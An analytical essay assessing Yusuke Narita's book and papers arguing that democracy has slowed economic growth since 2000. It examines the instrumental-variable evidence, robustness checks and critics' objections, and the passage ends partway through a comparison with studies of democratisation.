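# Yusuke Narita's claim that democracy is failing: the argument and evidence in "22世紀の民主主義" (Democracy in the 22nd Century)

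## What does the book say has gone wrong with democracy?

*22世紀の民主主義* (*Democracy in the 22nd Century*) is a 2022 book by the Japanese economist Yusuke Narita. In its first chapter, Narita argues that democracies have done worse than other countries since about 2000, first in economic growth and then in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that democracy itself is the reason. The chapter draws on "The Curse of Democracy", a 2021 statistical paper he wrote with Ayumi Sudo, a Yale University student. Social scientists have disputed for decades whether democracy helps or harms an economy. Narita argues that it does harm, but did not before this century.

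When the book came out, Narita was an assistant professor of economics at Yale and ran a company in Japan, Hanjuku-kaso. The Japanese public knew him mainly from television and online shows. In *A Yale professor suggested mass suicide for old people in Japan*, a New York Times profile from February 2023, Rich and Hida report that he had hundreds of thousands of followers in Japan but was almost unknown among American academics. The headline refers to an online programme in late 2021 on which he offered mass suicide of the elderly as the solution to Japan's ageing. He later called the phrase "an abstract metaphor" and said he had stopped using it.

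SB Creative published the book in July 2022 as number 586 in SB Shinsho, a series of pocket paperbacks. It is 255 pages long, and its subtitle translates as "elections become algorithms and politicians become cats". In the first chapter, "Breakdown" (故障), Narita argues that democracy is malfunctioning. In "Struggle" (闘争), he considers repairs to politicians' incentives, the media, elections and the way people vote, and finds none of them sufficient. In "Escape" (逃走), he considers leaving democracy behind, as the rich leave tax systems behind, and concludes that this only avoids the problem. In "Conception" (構想), he proposes a democracy without elections, in which algorithms use data to work out what people want. Kazuya Sugitani (杉谷和哉, 2023) calls the book a bestseller in *成田悠輔 著『22世紀の民主主義』*, a review for a policy journal at Iwate Prefectural University.

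### The chain of claims

Narita had made the argument eleven months earlier in *The Future of Democracy*, an article published in the business daily Nihon Keizai Shimbun on 20 August 2021. He presented his work with Sudo to general readers, opening with the question of whether democracy had become a liability or was the victim of coincidence and unrelated factors.

Narita starts with economic growth. Between 2001 and 2019, non-democracies grew fast while democracies grew more slowly, and growth was slower still where politics was more responsive to public opinion. Japan is his main example of stagnation, but he also cites the rest of the democratic West and South America. He calls this the "lost two decades of democracies", a phrase Japanese readers would connect with their own country's "lost decades" after the crash of the early 1990s.

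Narita writes that in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, democracies recorded more COVID-19 deaths per million people than autocracies did, and their economies shrank more from 2019 levels. He concludes that democracies malfunction in emergencies as well as in normal times.

Narita says the growth pattern holds whether or not the analysis includes China and the G7 countries, and that it extends to autocracies in Africa and the Middle East. This answers the objection that the pattern merely reflects a few large countries, such as a rising China and a troubled United States. However, autocracies are also poorer on the whole, and poorer countries have more room to grow, which his reply does not address.

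According to Narita, democracies that were already wealthy grew faster than autocracies from the 1960s through the 1990s. Around the turn of the century, this advantage vanished and poor autocracies began to catch up. He notes the irony that this happened soon after the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had declared "the end of history", the final victory of democracy and capitalism. A fixed defect of democracy should have been visible in the earlier decades too, so Narita has to identify a cause that was absent or harmless in 1980.

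Up to this point, the argument shows only that one group of countries did worse than another in certain years. Narita's last step is a causal claim. He writes that democracy "is responsible" for the human and economic tolls of 2020, and that half the world is paying a "political tax" for its form of government, in lives and in lost output. The metaphor implies that countries could avoid these losses by changing their political system. That is true only if the same countries, with the same incomes and populations but a different system, would have grown faster and had fewer deaths.

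The book's first chapter follows the same course as Narita's 2021 article. Sugitani says the chapter uses a large amount of data to show that democracies performed poorly against the virus and in their economies. The two phrases, and the contrast with the late twentieth century as told here, come from the article. The tax metaphor also reappears in the book, whose third chapter includes the headings "Tax Havens as Metaphor" and "Toward a Democracy Haven?". The article has no equivalent of the book's fourth chapter. In it, Narita discussed two responses, struggling with democracy and fleeing from it, and ended by imagining the rich leaving for new states at sea or in space.

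### What "more democratic" and "slower growth" mean

Narita and Sudo base their claim that growth falls as democracy rises on the electoral democracy index from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project that scores countries with the help of country experts. The index combines clean elections, suffrage, and freedom of expression and association into one number between 0 and 1. It measures how democratic a country is in a given year, not whether it is becoming more democratic, so a country can score low while improving quickly.

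A raw difference of, say, 0.2 on such an index means little to most readers, so the paper measures differences in standard deviations. The standard deviation is a measure of spread, roughly the distance between a typical country and the average of all countries. To convert a score, one subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation:

standardised score = (country's score − average score) ÷ standard deviation

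The United States and China are about three standard deviations apart on the index. So if a study finds that countries one standard deviation higher grew *b* percentage points more slowly each year, the expected growth gap between two countries that far apart is about 3 × *b* points. This assumes that each step up the index goes with the same drop in growth.

Narita's claim concerns the growth rate of income, which is easy to confuse with its level. The claim is compatible with citizens of democracies being far richer throughout, as on average they are. In an invented example, one country has an income of $60,000 per person and grows at 1.5% a year, while another has $6,000 and grows at 6%. After nineteen years, the first has about $79,600 per person and the second about $18,200. The poorer country has tripled its income, yet the gap has widened from $54,000 to more than $61,000. At those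 rates, it would need about 53 years from the start to catch up.

The choice of index also affects what the figures can show. Sugitani observes that Narita objects in the book to elections as a method, not to democracy as such. But the index combines elections with free speech and free association, so low growth among high-scoring countries does not by itself show which of these is responsible. A reader could accept every figure in the first chapter and still doubt that elections are the part to replace.

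### The internet and the "explosion"

Critics of democracy have traditionally blamed the voters. In Japanese, the argument that popular government means government by a foolish crowd is called 衆愚論 (*shūgu-ron*). Masaaki Higashijima (東島雅昌, 2022) describes the argument in *民主主義は衆愚政治に陥りやすいのか？* ("Is democracy prone to mob rule?"). In this account, politicians want to win the next election, so they give the public "bread and circuses" and neglect the long run, which leads to budget deficits and hurts investment. A dictator with no election to face can plan ahead.

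Higashijima, a political scientist at Tohoku University, thinks the evidence counts against this. In his study of 131 countries, deficits worsened in election years in democracies whose institutions were still weak and in autocracies that hold elections their rulers cannot lose. Other research he cites finds pandering to voters less often in the most developed democracies, where it should be clearest if it were a fault of democracy itself.

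Narita argues that the growth of the internet and social media set off democracy's problems by spreading opinions in every direction, which ends in democracy's breakdown. Sugitani considers it distinctive that Narita does not make the mob-rule argument. Narita's explanation does not require voters to be less intelligent than earlier generations.

The second step concerns politicians, who have to respond to all this opinion. In the 2021 article, Narita treats their attentiveness as the fault to correct and suggests several remedies. One is to guarantee re-election to politicians who meet targets such as GDP growth, and another is to pay them by results. A third is a fixed term or a retirement age; he reasons that people who cannot extend their time in office have less reason to follow public opinion. He then dismisses all of these because the politicians who would have to pass them owe their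 jobs to the present system.

Meanwhile, the problems governments face have changed. Narita argues that viruses, IT businesses and online information can each set off an "explosion", growth too fast and too large for ordinary people to grasp. If infections double every three days, for example, a hundred cases become about a hundred thousand in a month. A government that waits until the public is alarmed has missed most of the period when it was easiest to act. He thinks the same is true of markets in which an early investor can take nearly everything. Success depends on spending money and limiting damage before the explosion, when there is little public pressure to do either.

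He therefore expects democracies to invest too little and react too late, and he reports findings consistent with this. In this century, investment has slowed and trade has weakened in democracies, and productivity has grown more slowly in both manufacturing and services. In 2020, democratic governments did not adopt comprehensive, drastic measures against the virus. He concludes that democracy may be destined to give way to "the despotism of science and the tyranny of intellect".

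The explanation fits the timing better than the mob-rule argument does. Voters were presumably no wiser in 1975, so ignorance cannot account for a change around 2000, whereas the spread of the internet could. But the article gives evidence only for the last step in the explanation, the changes in investment, trade and productivity. Narita does not measure social media use or whether politicians in democracies have become more sensitive to passing opinion. Autocracies also acquired the internet in these years, so the technology would have to do its damage mainly where governments answer to voters. That is plausible, but the explanation remains a hypothesis, and something else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern.

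Narita also doesn't fully break with the old complaint that voters are incompetent. He writes of events beyond "the ordinary person's capacity to understand", which repeats the complaint but excuses voters on the grounds that nobody could keep up.

### How reviewers received the chapter

Sugitani accepts the diagnosis, treating democracy's dysfunction as a fact that the first chapter demonstrates. He credits the book with solid references and reliable data despite its provocative tone, but he does not examine the statistics. His three objections concern what Narita wants to build. He asks whether a system that displayed everyone's preferences in real time might reveal that people want one thing today and another tomorrow, and so make decisions impossible. He doubts that evidence can settle value judgements, such as whether to amend Article 9, the pacifist clause of Japan's constitution. And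 he suspects that the deeper problem is nihilism, the loss of any shared standard for judging what people want, and that a machine for satisfying preferences would make it worse.

The first of these objections also applies to Narita's diagnosis, though Sugitani does not use it that way. In the first chapter, Narita says the trouble starts with a flood of instant opinion. Later in the book, he faults elections for being too slow to register opinion as it forms. Both claims could be true, but only if the data he wants to collect are steadier than what people post online.

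A second review of *22世紀の民主主義*, by the student Kyosuke Mido (御堂恭介), won an essay prize at Ryukoku University. Mido repeats as established the book's claims that democracy is deteriorating around the world and that the decline is accelerating most in democratic countries. His one reservation is that the proposed remedy, a system that reads people's wishes from their daily behaviour, makes everybody take part in politics, including those who would rather not. Neither he nor Sugitani is an economist testing an estimate, so their agreement is better evidence that the chapter persuaded readers than that its numbers are right.

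Higashijima reads the evidence the opposite way, though his essay does not mention Narita and came out in January 2022, six months before the book. He relies on a 2020 survey in which Colagrossi, Rossignoli and Maggioni pooled 2,047 statistical models from 188 papers and found that democracy has a positive effect on growth. The effect was clearer in recent studies with better methods. He adds that autocracies tend to inflate their growth figures, which should bias such comparisons in their favour. This is a serious objection to any general claim that democracy is bad for growth, but a weaker one to Narita's, because an average over studies of many periods can stay positive even if the relationship reversed in 2000.

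Higashijima's research on health is more direct evidence against the idea that listening to voters is the problem. He and Susumu Annaka studied infant mortality in 172 countries from 1800 to 2015. They found that governments shifted policy towards the poor soon after free elections arrived and that infant deaths then fell gradually, which suggests that attention to public opinion saved lives.

Phillip Lipscy studied 69 countries between 1800 and 2009 and found that more democratic countries were more prone to financial crises, partly because their governments responded slowly. Narita makes a similar complaint about speed, but Lipscy attributes the slowness to a different cause, the checks and balances that let courts and legislatures hold up a decision. These would slow a government down even if its leaders never looked at an opinion poll.

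## What data and method does the growth claim rest on?

The growth figures behind the book's first chapter come from Narita and Sudo's *Curse of Democracy* (2021) and cover 164 countries. Narita and Sudo averaged each country's annual GDP growth over 2001–2019. The mean across countries was 3.9%. They compared these averages with each country's score on the electoral democracy index in 2000. The early date matters because a weak economy can damage a democracy, so a later score would leave it unclear whether the slow growth or the low score came first.

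*Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025) updates the study with newer data on about 160 countries. Greece grew most slowly, at 0.1% a year, and China fastest, at 8.7%. On the standardised democracy index for 2000, where the average is 0, Sweden had the highest score, 1.4, just above the United States (1.3) and Japan (1.2). India scored 0.8, Russia −0.4 and China −1.6, while Saudi Arabia had the lowest score, −1.8. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between the scores of Mozambique and Mexico, or of Mexico and Denmark.

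The main estimates use each country's 2000 democracy score for the whole period. By 2019 India's score had fallen to −0.3 and Thailand's from 0.0 to −1.4, but India's growth in the 2010s still counts as that of a fairly democratic country. The estimates therefore concern the effect of being democratic in 2000, not the effect of democratisation.

Two other choices shape the results. First, the outcome is growth in total GDP, so population growth can raise a country's figure, although Narita's 2025 estimates are also negative for GDP per person. Second, each country is weighted by the size of its economy. In the 2025 data, the United States had a GDP of about $10.3 trillion in 2000, while El Salvador, the median country, had $11.7 billion. The United States therefore gets almost 900 times as much weight as El Salvador, and about 31% of the total.

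### From correlation to cause

The simplest analysis draws a straight line through the countries:

growth = *a* + *b* × democracy score + error

*a* is the growth rate of a country with an average score, *b* is the slope, and the error is the difference between a country's actual growth and the growth the line predicts. In the 2021 paper, *b* is −1.7, which means that a country one standard deviation more democratic than another grew, on average, 1.7 percentage points more slowly each year. That is a large difference when the average country grew at 3.9%. The 2025 figure is almost the same, −1.6.

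The slope does not show that democracy slowed growth, because democracies also differed from other countries in other ways that affect growth. Japan, for example, had the oldest population in the data in 2000, with a median age of 41. A country with few young people entering work would probably grow slowly under any government. Democracies were also richer on the whole, and poorer countries tend to grow faster as they catch up. Researchers can add such differences to the equation as controls, but only if they have thought of them and can measure them.

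If a lottery had assigned political systems to countries, none of this would matter, because old and young countries, or rich and poor ones, would have had the same chance of becoming democracies. An instrumental variable is a substitute for the lottery. It is a factor, usually from long ago, that pushed certain countries towards democracy and has no other connection with their growth today. The researcher then uses only the differences in democracy that this factor explains.

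One of Narita and Sudo's instruments is the death rate of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson introduced it to economics in 2001. They argued that Europeans settled where they could survive and built institutions there that protected their own liberties, but set up regimes to extract resources, with few checks on the government, in places where disease killed too many of them. Those institutions outlasted colonial rule, so the old death rates still help predict which former colonies are democratic.

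The calculation, two-stage least squares, has two equations. The first predicts democracy from the instrument:

democracyᵢ = α₁ + β₁Zᵢ + γ₁Xᵢ + ε₁ᵢ

The second relates growth to the democracy score that the first equation predicts, in place of the actual score:

growthᵢ = α₂ + β₂(predicted democracyᵢ) + γ₂Xᵢ + ε₂ᵢ

*i* stands for a country, *Z* for the instrument (here the logarithm of settler mortality) and *X* for any controls, such as climate. The α terms are constants and the ε terms are errors. The coefficient of interest is β₂, the change in annual growth caused by a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy.

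With one instrument and no controls, β₂ is simply one slope divided by another. In the 2025 paper, each unit of log mortality lowers a country's democracy score by 0.8, using the index for 2019. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit also goes with growth 2 points a year faster. Dividing 2 by −0.8 gives −2.5, so one standard deviation more democracy costs 2.5 points of growth. (Narita describes the 0.8 as the effect of doubling mortality. But the variable is a natural logarithm, and one unit of it is a 2.7-fold increase. Doubling lowers the score by about 0.55.)

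The division gives the effect of democracy only if settler deaths affect recent growth through democracy alone, an assumption called the exclusion restriction. Narita and Sudo observe that former colonies where many Europeans died have grown faster in this century than those where Europeans survived, and they attribute the whole difference to political systems.

### Five sets of instruments

The other four sets of instruments also come from well-known studies of why some countries are rich:

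- **Population density around 1500.** Europeans tended to settle in sparsely populated places and bring their institutions with them. In densely populated places, they could profit more by exploiting the people already there.
- **British legal origin.** Former colonies with English common law are more democratic today than those with French, German or Scandinavian civil law. The reasoning is that common law gave individuals more protection against the state.
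- **European languages.** The shares of people who grew up speaking English, or any of five major Western European languages, serve as a measure of Western influence. The data are from 1992.
- **Crops and minerals.** Some crops were most profitable on large plantations worked by slaves, which left most people with few rights. Others suited middle-class farmers. This set records whether a country produced each of eight crops, including sugarcane, rubber and wheat, and whether it mined copper or silver.

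The first two of these, like settler mortality, apply only to places once under European rule, while the language and crop sets also cover other countries.

Narita deliberately chose instruments that earlier researchers had used to argue that Western institutions help economies, so a different answer for this century should reflect a change in the world rather than in method. But the studies also measure different outcomes. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson tried to explain how rich countries had become by 1995, while Narita and Sudo tried to explain how fast they grew after 2000. Good institutions could have made a country rich by 1995 and left it with less room for fast growth afterwards. Both results would then be correct, even if nothing about democracy had changed.

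Each estimate below is the change in annual growth for a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy, without controls. The standard errors and numbers of countries come from the 2025 paper.

| Instrument set | 2021 estimate | 2025 estimate | Standard error, 2025 | Countries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settler mortality | −2.2 | −2.5 | 0.3 | 81 |
| Population density around 1500 | −2.3 | −2.2 | 0.4 | 86 |
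| British legal origin | −1.8 | −1.8 | 0.5 | 90 |
| European languages | −1.2 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 132 |
| Crops and minerals | −2.4 | −2.2 | 0.5 | 138 |

All ten estimates are negative, and the median is −2.2 in both versions. Narita's 2025 estimates for night-time light, which satellites measure and governments cannot easily falsify, have a median of −2.3.

A standard error measures how far chance could have moved an estimate. As a rule of thumb, the true value lies within two standard errors on either side. For settler mortality in 2025, that range runs from −3.1 to −1.9, well away from zero. For languages, it runs from −2.8 to +0.8, so the data are compatible with no effect or even a small benefit. Narita writes that all five strategies show significant harm, but his figures support this for only four. The exception, languages, is also one of the two sets that reach beyond former colonies.

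The instrumental estimates are mostly larger than the plain correlation. We would expect them to be smaller if democracies grew slowly partly because of their age or wealth and the instruments removed that part. Errors in the democracy index could explain the increase, since noise in the index flattens the slope of a simple regression. The instruments could also be linked to growth other than through democracy, which could make the estimates larger.

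### The United States and China

At 2.2 points for each of the roughly three standard deviations between the United States and China, political systems alone would make China grow faster by

3 × 2.2 = 6.6 percentage points a year.

China actually grew at 8.7% a year in 2001–2019 and the United States at about 2%, a gap of 6.7 points that almost perfectly matches the prediction. *Curse of Democracy* puts the two countries 2.8 standard deviations apart on the 2000 index, which the growth estimates use. With that index, the prediction is slightly further off at 6.2 points, more than nine-tenths of the actual gap.

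That is hard to believe because, taken literally, it means China would have grown only 2% to 2.5% a year with America's political system. This is slower than the typical country in the data, even though China was still poor and had hundreds of millions of farm workers who could move to factories. Narita could reply that some rival explanations for China's growth, such as its very high investment, are results of autocracy and so should count toward autocracy's total effect. This is reasonable for investment, but not for China's low income in 2000, which was already in place when the period began.

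The estimate fits other pairs of countries badly. India was 2.4 standard deviations more democratic than China in 2000, which implies a growth gap of about 5.3 points, but India grew 6% to 7% a year, so the actual gap was closer to 2 points. Saudi Arabia was less democratic than China and should have grown slightly faster, but no country in the data grew faster than China. Because the estimate is an average effect, these two exceptions do not refute it. One pair that fits well also does little to confirm it, especially when the two economies are so large that the weighting pulls the estimates towards them wherever both are in the sample.

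### How democracy is supposed to slow growth

To look for the causes of slow growth, Narita and Sudo reran the same two equations with other outcomes, such as the growth of investment or trade. If democracy also lowers one of these outcomes, that outcome may be a channel through which democracy slows growth.

In the 2021 paper, democracy slows growth through less investment and less trade, and has no effect on productivity. This conflicts with Narita's newspaper article, which reported slower productivity growth in manufacturing and services. The most likely explanation is that he wrote productivity when he meant value added. In a version of *Curse of Democracy* that Yale's Cowles Foundation issued as a discussion paper, Narita and Sudo list slower growth in "value added" in the same two sectors. Value added is the value of what an industry produces minus the cost of the materials and services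 it buys. It can grow slowly because firms invest less or hire fewer people, even if productivity grows at its usual rate.

By 2025 the list of channels was longer. Using all the instruments together, Narita estimated that one standard deviation more democracy lowers annual growth in

- imports by 3.9 points and exports by 3.4, against averages of almost 10%,
- spending on research and development by 2.1 points,
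- capital investment by 0.6 points,
- secondary school enrolment by 1.0 point,
- total factor productivity, the part of output that extra capital and labour do not explain, by 0.4 points.

He also found that protectionism, populist rhetoric, hate speech by major parties and political polarisation rose faster in more democratic countries, by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations for each standard deviation of democracy. He argues that as voters and parties in democracies became more hostile to foreigners and more short-sighted, governments restricted trade, firms and states invested less in the future, and growth slowed.

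The evidence is stronger for some of these links than for others. The results for trade, capital investment and protectionism hold with each of the five sets of instruments separately. The productivity result is clear with settler mortality and population density but not with the other three sets, and with legal origin it is almost zero. For hate speech, no set gives a clear result alone, and two give estimates in the opposite direction. The hate speech effect appears only when Narita combines all the instruments, which reduces the sample to 72 countries.

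The equations also don't show that one link leads to the next. Narita estimates the effect of democracy on populism and, separately, its effect on trade, but not the effect of populism on trade. Weak import growth may also be as much a result of slow economic growth as a cause of it, since a country that grows slowly for any reason will buy fewer imports.

The new political measures bring the academic work closer to the book, in which Narita blames the internet and social media for starting democracy's decline. But in 2025 he addresses this cause only in a footnote, where he says it is possible that mobile internet and social media caused the political decline, but hard to prove for lack of data. The book's explanation for why democracy began to fail around 2000 was still untested three years after it appeared.

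### The caveats

Narita and Sudo ended the 2021 paper by warning that their findings are not a general case against democracy. Narita repeated the warning in 2025, writing that he does not consider democracy "undesirable overall" or authoritarianism preferable. His reasons are that democracy has value as a fair procedure whatever its economic results, and that it may still do better in the long run or in areas other than growth.

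Narita also looked at outcomes other than economic growth. He found that in 2001–2019, one standard deviation more democracy slowed the annual growth of carbon dioxide emissions per person by 2.7 percentage points and the annual growth of the richest 1%'s share of income by 0.4 points. He found no clear effect on life satisfaction between 2010 and 2019. He suggests that democracies may be giving up some economic growth for equality and a cleaner environment. The emissions figure only weakly supports this, because an economy that grows more slowly usually burns less fuel even if no one chose to cut emissions.

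The popular version has no such caveats. In a newspaper article published within weeks of the September 2021 paper, Narita describes citizens enduring "failure after failure of a democracy". He hedges some sentences with "may" or "appears", but he never mentions that democracy could be worth keeping for reasons other than growth and public health. The paper's language has since moved further from the article's. In 2025, Narita dropped the word "curse" from the title and closed the paper by asking how democracy can adapt to meet economic and social goals, whereas in the article he had called the attempt to reform it possibly "preordained to fail".

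## Does the growth evidence show that democracy is the cause?

In Narita's data, more democratic countries clearly grew more slowly between 2001 and 2019, but it is much less clear that they would have grown faster under less democratic governments. By the time the book came out, Narita and Sudo had already answered several objections in *Curse of Democracy* by repeating their estimates with controls for initial GDP, with other weightings, without the United States and China, and for 1980–2000. Unless otherwise stated, the figures below come from the 2025 paper, in which Narita repeats these checks with newer data and adds others.

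### Catch-up growth

Poor countries can grow quickly by copying technology that rich countries had to invent. Autocracies are poorer on average, so they could outgrow democracies even if political systems had no effect on growth. Narita's instrumental variables solve this problem only if they are unrelated to income, but economists first used them to explain why some countries are rich.

Mitsuo Shiota (2022) makes this objection to Narita and Sudo in a blog post, *Does democracy cause slower economic growth in the 21st century?* He draws causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. The exclusion restriction allows only one path from the instrument to growth:

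instrument → democracy → growth

Shiota adds income per head, which opens a second path:

instrument → income → growth

Former colonies where few settlers died, for example, are now richer as well as more democratic, so they have less catching up to do. The method then counts their slower growth as an effect of democracy.

Narita argues that his five sets of instruments have different flaws, so they should not all bias the results in the same direction. The diseases that killed settlers may still hold back growth, which would make democracy look better than it is. Dense population may help growth through larger markets, which would make democracy look worse. But his list of likely errors leaves out catch-up growth, the tendency of poorer countries to grow faster. Low settler mortality, sparse early population and European languages are all associated with higher incomes today, so catch-up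 growth would make democracy look worse in at least three of the five sets.

His more direct reply is to control for income, which shrinks the correlation from −1.6 to −1.3. It shrinks to −1.0, with a standard error of 0.4, when he also controls for total GDP, climate, population density and median age. The controls remove almost two-fifths of the correlation, but a clear correlation remains.

The table shows how this and three other changes affect the instrumental estimates. Each figure is the effect of one standard deviation more democracy on annual growth in 2001–2019, in percentage points, with its standard error in brackets.

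| Instrument set | Main estimate | Controlling for income per head | Controlling for continent | Countries unweighted | Without US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settler mortality | −2.5 (0.3) | −3.1 (0.8) | −0.9 (0.9) | −1.0 (0.4) | −2.6 (0.8) |
| Population density | −2.2 (0.4) | −2.1 (0.6) | −0.8 (0.8) | −1.2 (0.3) | −1.9 (1.0) |
| British legal origin | −1.8 (0.5) | +1.4 (5.1) | −0.8 (0.5) | −2.2 (2.1) | +3.9 (8.6) |
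| European languages | −1.0 (0.9) | −1.6 (0.6) | +1.5 (1.5) | −1.1 (0.2) | −0.4 (1.2) |
| Crops and minerals | −2.2 (0.5) | −2.1 (0.8) | −2.8 (0.5) | −1.2 (0.3) | −1.6 (0.5) |
| All together | −2.1 (0.2) | −2.1 (0.3) | −1.1 (0.4) | −1.3 (0.3) | −1.4 (0.4) |

Four of the five sets still give a clearly negative estimate when Narita controls for income per head. This is his best answer to the catch-up objection. The answer is weaker when he also controls for climate, population density and median age, because only the population density set then stays clearly negative on its own.

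Shiota notes that Narita and Sudo had already controlled for income in 2021, but he argues that doing so creates a new problem. Oil and gas make a country richer, tend to concentrate power, and bring fast growth when prices are high. Suppose two former colonies have the same income, but far more settlers died in one of them. That country probably has some other source of wealth, such as oil. So among countries with equal incomes, the instrument, settler mortality, is partly a sign of natural resources, even if the two are unrelated across all countries. Statisticians call income a collider in this case. Shiota suspects that Narita and Sudo's estimates reflect resource prices, which were low in the 1980s and 1990s and higher afterwards.

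He does not test this idea, and it does not easily explain China's boom, which came mainly from manufacturing. But Narita has not answered the objection, because none of his checks controls for oil and gas.

Catch-up growth could also explain why the pattern appeared when it did. In the 1990s, economists had found little sign that poor countries were catching up with rich ones. Kremer, Willis and You (2021) added 25 years of data in *Converging to Convergence* and found that poor countries had been catching up since about 2000. If so, poor autocracies would have started growing faster than rich democracies around then without any change in how democracy works.

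Acemoglu and Molina (2021) dispute that finding in *Comment on "Converging to Convergence"*. They find no major change in how countries converge, and trace the apparent change to a lack of country fixed effects, which are terms that absorb each country's lasting characteristics so that the analysis compares a country with its own past. They also find that the effect of democracy is, if anything, slightly larger than it was decades ago. Their comment weakens the catch-up explanation and also contradicts Narita's reversal. Narita cannot add fixed effects to his main estimates because he has only one growth rate and one democracy score for each country.

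### Problems with the instruments

Economists have long argued about the settler mortality data. In 2012, David Albouy objected that Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson had filled gaps in the records with death rates from other countries and treated the deaths of soldiers and bishops as typical of settlers. Once he allowed for this, the link between mortality and institutions no longer held. Acemoglu has replied that Albouy dropped about half the sample.

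The debate resumed in 2026, when *The Economist* attacked Acemoglu's work. The economics blogger Noah Smith responded that many of the criticisms were fair but that the whole field has a problem with shaky results. The criticism doesn't help Narita, because if the instruments are unsound, his own result is also in doubt.

Smith also warns that if an estimate from comparing countries shrinks as researchers add controls, the rest of it may come from differences they have not thought of. Narita's estimates shrink a great deal when he compares countries only with others on the same continent. Four of the five sets no longer give a clear result, and the language estimate turns positive. Much of the apparent effect of democracy may therefore be a difference between fast-growing Asia and slower-growing Europe and the Americas. Narita concludes that the effect is significant within each continent,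 but the table cannot support that conclusion because he estimates one average effect for all of them.

Another weakness is that most of the instruments predict democracy poorly. Economists measure this with the F-statistic and usually want a value of at least 10. For predicting democracy in 2019, Narita's main results give 9.7 for settler mortality, 27.2 for population density, 12.0 for legal origin, 4.3 for languages and 6.4 for crops and minerals. But the growth estimates use democracy in 2000. For that year, another of his tables implies 5.6 for settler mortality, 14.3 for population density, 5.9 for legal origin, 2.7 for languages and 4.2 for crops and minerals, so only population density reaches 10.

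Weak instruments can make standard errors misleadingly small. A set with many weak instruments, such as the crops and minerals set, also pulls the estimate towards the plain correlation. But Narita reports that most of the estimates pass a stricter test designed for weak instruments, and he finds it reassuring that different sets of instruments give similar results.

He also tries two methods that allow some of the instruments to be invalid. Both keep only instruments that give similar estimates. The seven resulting estimates for growth in 2001–2019 are all negative, but only two are statistically significant, and the crops and minerals estimate shrinks from −2.2 to −0.8. Narita describes these results as consistent with the main ones, with larger standard errors. The signs do match, but most of the estimates are also consistent with no effect. The methods also would not help if catch-up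 growth distorts most of the instruments in the same direction, because the distorted instruments would give similar estimates.

Researchers usually assume that democracy has the same effect on growth in every country. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, argues that this assumption matters greatly for instrumental estimates. If the effect varies, an instrument captures it mainly in the countries whose politics the instrument shaped. We may then learn little about Japan, Narita's main example of stagnation, from an estimate based on colonial history.

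### The weight of the United States and China

Narita weights countries by GDP, which gives the United States about 31% of the total weight. He defends this choice on the grounds that the outcome being studied is GDP growth. The weighted estimate describes where the world's output grew. An unweighted estimate seems better suited to a claim about what a political system does to a country, because it describes the typical country.

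Without weights, the estimates are about half as large, with a median of −1.2. But four of the five are clearly negative, including the language estimate, which was not clearly negative with weights. So the weighting exaggerates the effect, but the effect remains without it. At −1.2, the three standard deviations between the United States and China would account for 3.6 points of growth a year instead of 6.6.

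The results weaken more when the United States and China are left out. Only the estimates based on settler mortality and on crops and minerals remain clearly negative, although the one based on population density comes close. The language estimate is near zero, and the legal origin estimate has such a large standard error that it is almost uninformative. When Narita adds his controls for climate, population density and age, no estimate is clearly different from zero, even the one that uses all the instruments together. He writes that the two countries alone do not drive the results. The estimates without controls partly support this, but those with controls do not.

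Dropping the two countries also removes two from each sample of former colonies, so China must be in those samples, though Europeans ruled only small parts of it. China seems to matter more than the rich democracies do, because four sets stay clearly negative when Narita removes the G7 countries and keeps China.

China is also an unusual autocracy. In a survey of research on what democracy delivers, the Oxford political scientist Maya Tudor (2025) points out that autocracies have been overrepresented among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies in every decade since the 1960s. Weighting by GDP gives China, one of the great successes, far more influence than the many small autocracies that stagnated.

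### Do autocracies inflate their growth?

Governments that control the press and the statistics office can exaggerate growth with little risk of exposure. Tudor cites a study by Christopher Magee and John Doces, who used satellite images to estimate that dictatorships overstate annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The unweighted estimate of −1.2 implies a 2.4-point difference between two countries two standard deviations apart, and exaggeration could account for up to three-fifths of that.

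Narita replies with estimates based on night-time light, which is hard to falsify. The satellite data cover 155 countries in 2001–2013 and come from Luis Martinez's 2022 study of how far to trust dictators' growth figures. Narita estimates that one standard deviation more democracy slowed the growth of light by 1.6 to 2.8 points a year, depending on the instruments. As with GDP, only the estimate that uses language as an instrument is unclear.

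The light data are good evidence that false statistics did not create the whole pattern. They are weaker evidence of the pattern's size, because light grew faster than GDP. The median light estimate of −2.3 is a third of average light growth, while the GDP estimate of −2.2 is 58% of average GDP growth.

Light also shows catch-up growth, since it spreads fastest where people are getting electricity for the first time. It grew by 0.8% a year in the United Kingdom and by 48.1% in Cambodia. When Narita controls for income per head, the plain correlation between democracy and light halves, from −1.6 to −0.8. Without the United States and China, the estimate from all the instruments together is −0.5, with a standard error of 0.5. Using satellite data avoids the problem of dishonest governments, but the light data have the other weaknesses of the GDP data.

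### Being democratic and becoming democratic

Narita compares democracies with other countries. The best-known study on the other side, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, follows countries before and after they change. It finds that democratisation raises GDP per head by about 20% in the long run. The data run from 1960 to 2010, and the model is

log GDPᵢₜ = βDᵢₜ + γ₁ log GDPᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + … + γ₄ log GDPᵢ,ₜ₋₄ + αᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

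*D* is 1 if country *i* is a democracy in year *t* and 0 if it is not. The four past values of GDP matter because countries often democratise during an economic crisis, and a recovery could otherwise look like a benefit of democracy. The α terms are the country fixed effects, and the δ terms capture whatever affects all countries in a given year. Each year's gain carries over into the next, so the long-run effect is larger than β:

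long-run effect = β ÷ (1 − γ₁ − γ₂ − γ₃ − γ₄)

Narita extended this model to 2020. For 1960–2020, he finds an immediate gain of 1.16% and γ terms that add up to 0.960, which gives a long-run gain of 28.6%. Most of that gain comes within 25 years, adding a little under one percentage point to growth each year.

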